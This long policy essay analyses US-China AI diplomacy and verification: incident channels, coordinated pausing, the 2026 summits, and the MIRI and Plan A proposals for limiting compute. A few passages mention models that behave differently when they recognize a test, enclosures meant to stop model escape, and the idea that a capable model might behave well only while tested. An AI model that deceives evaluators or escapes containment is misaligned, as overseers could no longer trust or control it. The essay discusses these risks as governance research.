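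But a channel only helps if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments also have reasons not to send warnings. An honest report of an AI accident reveals what the model can do and embarrasses the company that built it, and a rival may still not believe it was an accident.

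One remedy, proposed by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, is for the two governments to agree in advance on which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would start with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already in the news (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Chan's approach could begin sooner, but each government would decide case by case whether to share information, and would be most tempted to withhold it about the most important incidents.

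Sharing safety methods also needs little trust. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, suggested that the two countries compare how they test models that may behave differently when they recognize a test, and how they build enclosures that models can't escape. Neither country has to slow down to do this, and each benefits if the other's models are less likely to escape. But a laboratory with better safety methods may feel able to move faster, which limits the benefit.

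In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that official talks should remain a modest exchange of this kind, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls. That would protect the talks from the dispute over chips, but it would also rule out the compensation that might persuade China to accept anything more ambitious.

### Small moves that invite an answer

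Charles Osgood designed his method, graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, for rivals who trust each other too little to sign an agreement. A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invites a response in kind. It keeps making small concessions for a while even if the rival does nothing. If the rival responds, the next concessions can be larger, and if the rival takes advantage, the government retaliates in proportion. No single concession may endanger the government's security. Kennedy's steps towards the 1963 test ban followed roughly this pattern.

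For AI, Washington might announce that for 60 days no American laboratory would start a larger training run than any it had already completed. In the earlier example, this would shorten America's six-month lead by at most two months. If China made the same move alone, it would go from six months behind to eight. Going first is therefore less risky for the leader, but the leader also has the most to gain from racing.

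A concession small enough to be safe may also be too small to reassure a rival. If no American company had planned a larger run in those 60 days, the United States would give up nothing by making the announcement, and Beijing would learn nothing from it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a gesture reassures a rival only if a government planning to exploit the rival's trust would be unwilling to make it.

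Suppose a sincere government expects to gain 6 from mutual restraint, while an exploitative one expects to gain 4 by lulling its rival. Both would make a gesture that cost 3, so it proves nothing, but only the sincere government would make one that cost 5. Now suppose AGI offers a decisive advantage, and the exploitative government expects to gain 50. It would then be willing to fake any gesture that a sincere government could afford. **The more that being first decides, the harder it is for either government to prove its good faith by making sacrifices.**

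Safer first steps are those that would set back an exploitative government more than a sincere one. When Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that he would withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, he gave up forces that a Soviet leader planning a surprise attack would have needed. Letting foreign observers interview a laboratory's staff could work similarly, because an honest government would lose some privacy, while one hiding a project there might lose everything it hoped to gain.

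### Promising to pause if others do

A company or government can also promise, as Anthropic did in June 2026, to stop if its rivals do. Nobody has to stop alone, but once the pause begins, everyone runs the risk that a rival will cheat. Whoever makes the promise gives up nothing if the others never join, so it is weak evidence of good faith. It is still useful because it gives the others a definite offer to accept or refuse.

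Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) sets out the most detailed scheme of this kind. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models, and would withhold related research. The developer or an outside auditor would then alert the other developers, who would also stop work on similar models. They would all resume only after the danger had been analyzed, precautions were in place and the models were confirmed to meet safety thresholds.

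Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. The weakest relies on public pressure, and a stronger one relies on an agreement among developers. In another, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all of those developers pause if any model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

All four depend on deciding what counts as failing a test, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. They cite a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that AGI laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that is much easier to agree with while "sufficiently" is undefined.

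Alaga and Schuett also leave open which models count as "similar". If only models about as capable as the failed one count, a company six months behind could keep working and catch up during a six-month pause. The pause would preserve the leader's advantage if much weaker models count too. The scheme also gives companies a reason not to look hard for dangers, since finding one means stopping. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers or letting an outsider inspect documents and interview employees. They warn that an agreement among competitors to pause could break antitrust law, though involving a third party might help.

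On 3 September 2026, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California took up a similar idea. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The laboratories would negotiate it jointly and third parties would verify it, but the statement doesn't propose what should trigger a slowdown or how long it should last. The lawmakers present the framework as a stopgap because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. They have hardly any influence over companies in Beijing, though they have some over companies in California and New York.

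In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tries to define what a slowdown would involve. It proposes that the US government identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for that research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work, or to serving customers with existing models. IFP thinks that under such a rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

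This would be easier for companies to accept than a full stop, because they would keep earning money from their chips, but harder for a foreign government to trust, since the chips could go back to research within days. IFP wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. It also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, so Beijing may reasonably ask whether the guidelines or the lead is the real aim.

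### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which saw the talks as a specialized way to manage risks. China seemed to treat them more as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate. The Geneva meeting stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

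In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning otherwise, so the promise required them to give up almost nothing, and they set up no way to verify it. But both governments had now accepted the principle at the highest level.

Experts kept talking unofficially. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai to compare ways of ranking AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS (2025), a research center at Tsinghua University that took part. Yuyuan Tantian later named risk ranking as a topic for the official talks, which suggests that such groundwork can be useful.

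Trump and Xi agreed to launch an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement the following week, The Standard (2026) reported. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favored exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but said at the time that China wouldn't accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone.

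Global Times reported that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Using the trade channel helped because senior officials were already meeting there regularly, but it also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side, and they match closely apart from the name of the technology and one preposition. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council expected it "in November 2026", so only the American wording would allow a meeting before that month. In both versions the purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which is less than negotiating.

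The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two days later, Beijing said it still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

These agreements don't limit what either country may build. An American laboratory could still double its largest training run, and a Chinese one could let its models design their successors. The incident channel is worth having because it might keep a misunderstanding from starting a war. But Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according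 to EconoTimes.

### The November round

Bessent expected Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, with exchanges on testing methods and keeping humans in charge. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary listed neither topic. Yuyuan Tantian had reported a somewhat different agenda, which also included giving more countries a voice.

The leaders met on 19 November, and their governments described the results differently.

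| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | AI should always remain under human control |
| Safety rules | "Minimum guardrails", which the leaders didn't define | More communication and coordination on AI security risks |
| Purpose of cooperation | Trump named "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy | Xi spoke of guarding against risks |

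The military pledge goes further than the Lima statement because it covers all major military action, not only nuclear weapons. Bessent said AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military pledge. Until Beijing confirms the pledge, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

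The "minimum guardrails" are even vaguer. Trump told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it.

There is still no public sign of a separate November session. Officials may have met without publicity, or Washington may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Either way, the exchange seems to have produced no shared testing methods, list of reportable incidents or schedule for further sessions. Experts at an October Brookings event had hoped for the modest results of a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan had thought both feasible.

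Trump and Xi could still name the officials who will answer an alert, and agree on the first few kinds of incident to report, when they meet in Miami in mid-December. Neither step would require any laboratory to slow down.

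## Can a large agreement be checked, and survive a breakdown?

Countries can warn each other about accidents with little inspection, but a limit on AI training would require a great deal, and inspection has its own dangers. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that these dangers are the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Inspectors must see enough to prove that a country is complying, but if they see too much, their government learns how to defeat that country. A deal is possible only if inspectors can prove compliance with no more access than the country can safely allow.

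### Enough access, but not too much

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Its leaders had some reason to obstruct them, since American intelligence agencies used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's government, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed his security services. Full access might have proved that Iraq had disarmed, but it would also have helped an enemy find Saddam.

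AI creates a similar problem. To check that a data center isn't training a forbidden model, inspectors may need to see what programs its chips are running. That access could also expose a company's best algorithms, its customers' data and weak points that a saboteur could use.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors need more access when military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, that access reveals more information unrelated to the agreement, so cooperation is hardest when both conditions hold.

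The same chips can train a model for hospitals one week and a model for cyberwarfare the next, and companies and governments also depend on them for other work. Limiting the amount of training avoids part of this difficulty, because inspectors can measure the size of a training run without judging its purpose. But such a limit stops useful civilian models as well as dangerous ones.

Inspectors would still have to tell training from ordinary use. One method is to slow the connections between racks of chips, because chips training a large model together must keep exchanging updates, while chips running a model for customers send mostly text. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send a full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter. Developers are learning to train with fewer exchanges, so nobody knows how much slower connections would hinder a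 determined cheater.

Inspectors could also record the data entering and leaving the racks and rerun a random sample of the computations to confirm that an approved model produced the outputs. If they rerun one computation in 1,000 and an operator slips in 5,000 forbidden ones, the chance of missing them all is 0.7 percent (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). But whoever reruns the computations needs the model and the customers' text, so stronger verification again requires giving up some secrecy. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a computation was correct without revealing the model, but these proofs are still extremely slow to produce.

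A simpler check would cover only totals, such as the computing power used to train each model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that this would be enough.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out MIRI's proposal for a halt that might last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. It would work as follows:

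1. The coalition bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, meaning basic steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs need neither.
2. Governments find the existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and they track new chips from the factory.
3. Anyone who holds more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
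4. The coalition bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect.
5. Countries that refuse to join face export controls and then sanctions. As a last resort, members disrupt a project that is heading for superintelligence.

If an H100 does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, an owner outside the monitoring system could train small models but would need years to complete a forbidden run.

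The limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times what the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

Banning research is the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the ban but consider it necessary, because better algorithms would otherwise produce stronger models within the same limit. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approved. But checking this ban would still be much harder than counting chips, because a good algorithm can fit in a notebook.

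Scher and colleagues admit other drawbacks. The world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and computers. They reply to this last point that a race could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people, which would be far worse for freedom. That is a good reply if superintelligence is near, but someone who thinks it is 50 years away would get little in return for accepting the surveillance.

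MIRI also accepts that a country could break out of the agreement quickly, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might make a breakout take a decade or more, but MIRI chose the weaker agreement so that people could keep using today's AI.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, describes a slowdown rather than a halt. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

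The US and Chinese governments first take joint control of new chips. Few companies can design advanced chips, and fewer can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Both governments tell the factories to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check compliance.

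They then count the existing chips and move them to licensed data centers, which each side lets the other audit. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarize an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

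Companies keep developing AI below a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, development stops at roughly the level of the best human experts. The systems stay in guarded data centers, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and work on alignment for years before anyone builds more capable ones.

Each country also puts its new computers in data centers that the other can destroy without bombing its homeland. America's are in Mongolia and China's are in Canada. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that rivals could hold kill switches for each other's chips. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

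Plan A also addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem in an unusual way, by requiring companies to publish all their AI research, though their customers' conversations would stay private. This would remove much of the danger of inspection, because the secrets inspectors might steal would already be public. It would also give up most of the American lead.

Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely. Rodriguez and Cox report that by late July the plan's writers gave something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

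### The hidden chips

Alexander writes that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The estimate behind the 1.5 percent figure is a range that depends on several assumptions. *Additional research for Plan A*, which outlines work the AI Futures Project would like to see done, comes with a discussion that quotes the estimate from the project's supplement on covert programs. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States also does its part well. Under those assumptions, it gives an 80 percent chance that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power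 without leaving unambiguous evidence. The 1.5 percent figure is just above that range, and the project leaves perhaps a 10 percent chance that China would hide more than 1.4 percent.

Those percentages refer to the *world's* computing power, but Alexander concludes that 98.5 percent of *China's* chips would be under inspection. In the scenario, China has about 8 percent of the world's computing power before the deal. If it hid 1.4 percent of the world's total, it would be hiding more than a sixth of its own computing power (1.4 ÷ 8 = 17.5 percent).

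Recent experience with export controls also suggests that chips are hard to track. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China by routes including university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cites news reports of tens to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in 2024, so outsiders evidently can't count them to within a factor of ten. Counting should be easier under Plan A, because both governments would control the factories and open their records. But a government that meant to cheat would start by falsifying those records.

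#### Why a small share might not matter

The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to produce a superintelligence. AI research requires many experiments, which need chips. The project also couldn't buy more chips, because inspectors would be watching every chip factory.

How quickly a hidden project could advance depends on how many chips it has. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the leading open project could get through one in a year, a hidden project with a tenth as many chips would need about five years, and one with a hundredth as many would need about 25.

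If the leading project held 15 percent of the world's chips, the hidden project, with 1.5 percent, would have a tenth as many and would need five years, much less than a decade. If all the monitored chips worked together, the hidden project would need about 19 years. The claim is plausible, but it depends on how the open projects divide the chips and how long an intelligence explosion would take them. Inspectors would also have years to find the hidden site. The research project admits that its members had different intuitions about covert programs and remain very uncertain.

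### When training gets cheaper

Both proposals rely on counting chips, but the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year.

California's 2025 AI safety law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If training efficiency triples in a year, a developer could then match a model just above that threshold with a third of the operations, and the definition wouldn't cover the new model. A foreign government would also struggle to check such a limit from outside, because developers publish too little for confident estimates of many training runs. The government would need access to records or instruments in the data center.

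MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundred times lower, but it would also become less effective over time. With the same threefold fall each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years, and the agreement would permit it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year, which would reduce the time to 2.6 years.

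The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would soon have to inspect very small computers. If the 16-chip allowance fell to a third of its size each year, it would be about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues think monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

The agreement would then depend mostly on the ban on research. Even an imperfect ban that cut progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would make the hundredfold gap last more than 11 years instead of four. But a single discovery could shorten that time considerably. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 by itself.

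Hidden chips give Plan A the same weakness. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the improvements reached the hidden project, after four years its 1.5 percent of the world's chips could do about 1.2 times as much as all the world's chips could when the deal began (0.015 × 3⁴). The AI Futures Project proposes slowing algorithmic progress and relying mainly on building more chips, because ideas, unlike chips, leak to covert projects.

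Publishing all research could make the agreement easier to break. As Forethought describes the plan, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A hidden project could read about the forbidden ones and use them anyway. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to ban researchers from sharing such discoveries. The project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it was open to stricter rules if governments were willing. Another reader pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

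Chips still matter as compute needs fall, because researchers need them for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. This is a reason to limit the total computing power a company uses for research, as well as the size of its largest training run. Kokotajlo has suggested that, as an early step, companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research.

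### Deciding when to go further

A rising ceiling on AI capability requires repeated decisions about when to raise it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. American evaluators might conclude that a more capable model would be safe while Chinese evaluators disagree. If both governments must consent, either can block progress for as long as waiting suits it, but if either can go ahead alone, the ceiling doesn't limit either of them.

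Kokotajlo partly answers this by describing how the deal would run. He compares it to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials who didn't trust each other were in constant contact about who would do what. Under the deal, hundreds of people in each government would work out problems as they came up, rather than stopping once a treaty was signed.

That would help with practical matters, but the wartime allies also had serious disagreements. Stalin began asking for a second front in Europe in 1941, and his allies didn't land in Normandy until June 1944. Stalin had to keep fighting Hitler while he waited, but a government that got tired of waiting could leave an AI agreement.

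The safest rule seems to be to keep the ceiling in place until both sides agree to raise it, and Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. The rule would be easier to accept if the governments chose the tests before either knew whose models would pass. MIRI's agreement would give such decisions to an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The agreement's conditions for lifting the halt might include a field of alignment research with years of success and a consensus that its methods work, but Scher and colleagues leave the details open.

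People would also have to judge the evidence from inspections. Instruments can show that a data center used more electricity than expected, or that a rerun computation gave a different answer, but not whether the cause was cheating, a broken sensor or a harmless software change. Officials who distrust the other side will tend to assume it cheated. In early 2003 inspectors in Iraq had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States invaded anyway because its leaders believed Iraq was hiding them.

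More monitoring can reduce such disputes but not end them. For example, two governments could agree in advance that a certain reading entitles the other side to a visit within two days. They would then argue about whether the visit took place, which is easier to settle than what the reading meant. But no reading can show whether a model that passes every safety test is aligned, because a capable model might behave well only while being tested.

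### Dry tinder

Under Plan A, software stops advancing just before an intelligence explosion could start, but companies go on building data centers. Forethought compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. If the deal collapsed, companies would race with far more computing power than they had when software progress stopped.

The table uses Forethought's figures for the growth in computing power and the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times as fast. It assumes that an explosion beginning in 2030 would take a year.

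| If the deal collapses in | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | Same | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

A faster intelligence explosion leaves less time to correct mistakes and makes the pause less stable. If one project could secretly reach superintelligence in a week, every other project would have a reason to try to get there first. Companies would also have a stock of published but forbidden algorithms they could use immediately.

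How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would be without the deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 10 percent with no deal, 5 percent with a deal that holds, and 50 percent with a deal that collapses into a race. The deal is then worth making only if its chance of collapse is below 11 percent. For someone who puts the three risks at 60, 5 and 80 percent, the threshold is 73 percent.

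#### Would anyone destroy the data centers?

The AI Futures Project's remedy for the problem is mutually assured compute destruction. Each side's chips would stop working unless the other side kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop the messages and destroy America's data centers in Mongolia.

Forethought doubts that this would work. China would have to detect the cheating and respond within days or even hours, while the United States copied its models elsewhere and sent troops to defend its chips. China would also have to be willing to respond, knowing the United States would then destroy its data centers. The fear of retaliation that stops both sides from attacking in the nuclear standoff would here discourage China from punishing a violation.

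China might also weaken its own position by responding. In the scenario, it has 20 percent of the world's computing power by 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. Both also keep some chips in storage, out of each other's reach, in the same ratio as before the deal. If the two countries destroyed all the other chips, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. Surviving factories and robots could quickly replace the lost chips, so the two governments would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and with them most of the physical economy.

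Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without a human decision. This would make the threat believable, but it would also make mistakes much worse. With even a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in a decade is nearly 10 percent. Friedman also objects that a government with exposed data centers might feel it had to use them before they were destroyed, whereas a government with nuclear missiles on submarines can wait because the missiles can survive an attack. He adds that the plan treats the countries that host the data centers as convenient locations, although they are sovereign states.

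#### Fewer chips or slower software

An alternative is to stop building AI chips and let software improve slowly. If the agreement collapsed, the result would be less explosive because there would be less computing power to misuse. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that a version of the plan could work this way and might be easier to enforce.

The alternative has two drawbacks. Better software can leak to hidden projects. It may also be harder to control, because developers who can't add chips have more reason to adopt models that reason in a form people can't read. With plenty of chips, they could instead run large models that reason in ordinary language. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether a secret project or an open collapse of the agreement is the greater danger.

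Forethought leans toward limiting chips first because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments that started with too few chips could build more later, but if they started with too many, they would have to destroy extremely valuable property. Forethought is still sympathetic to Plan A overall, since it expects people will need to slow AI down at some point and considers the plan a concrete way to do it.

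### A safe way to end a deal

Treaties lapse and governments change, so each side needs to know what would happen if the other left. The most basic requirement is that the others have enough time to notice, decide and respond before a government that breaks out of the agreement can reach a decisive advantage.

By the figures behind the table, if noticing and responding to a violation takes a month, an explosion that would have taken a year can become at most 12 times as fast, so computing power can grow about 35-fold. If it takes a week, computing power can grow about 285-fold. Plan A's hundredfold growth by 2033 would be within the one-week limit but not the one-month limit, and its ten-thousandfold growth by 2040 would exceed both. Governments could therefore let the stock of chips grow only as regular exercises showed that they could catch violations quickly enough.

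A government that loses faith in the agreement also needs a legal way to leave, because otherwise it could only cheat. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice, which the United States gave before withdrawing. For AI, inspectors would have to stay in the data centers and the ceiling would have to remain in force throughout the notice period, or the announcement would start the race.

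If the deal collapsed, Kokotajlo would want both countries to return roughly to where they were before it, so he would destroy the data centers they had built since. But published algorithms can't be destroyed. China would keep what it had learned, and Forethought fears that its industrial strength could then let it win the race. Americans would have to accept that risk when they signed, or publish less and accept weaker inspection.

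Finally, governments need responses between doing nothing and destroying everything, and the "continue" messages could provide one. If China saw a suspicious reading from one American data center, it could withhold the messages for that site alone while inspectors investigated, then restore them if they found a faulty sensor. A false alarm would cost the owner a week's revenue, so China would have much less reason to hesitate over a real one.
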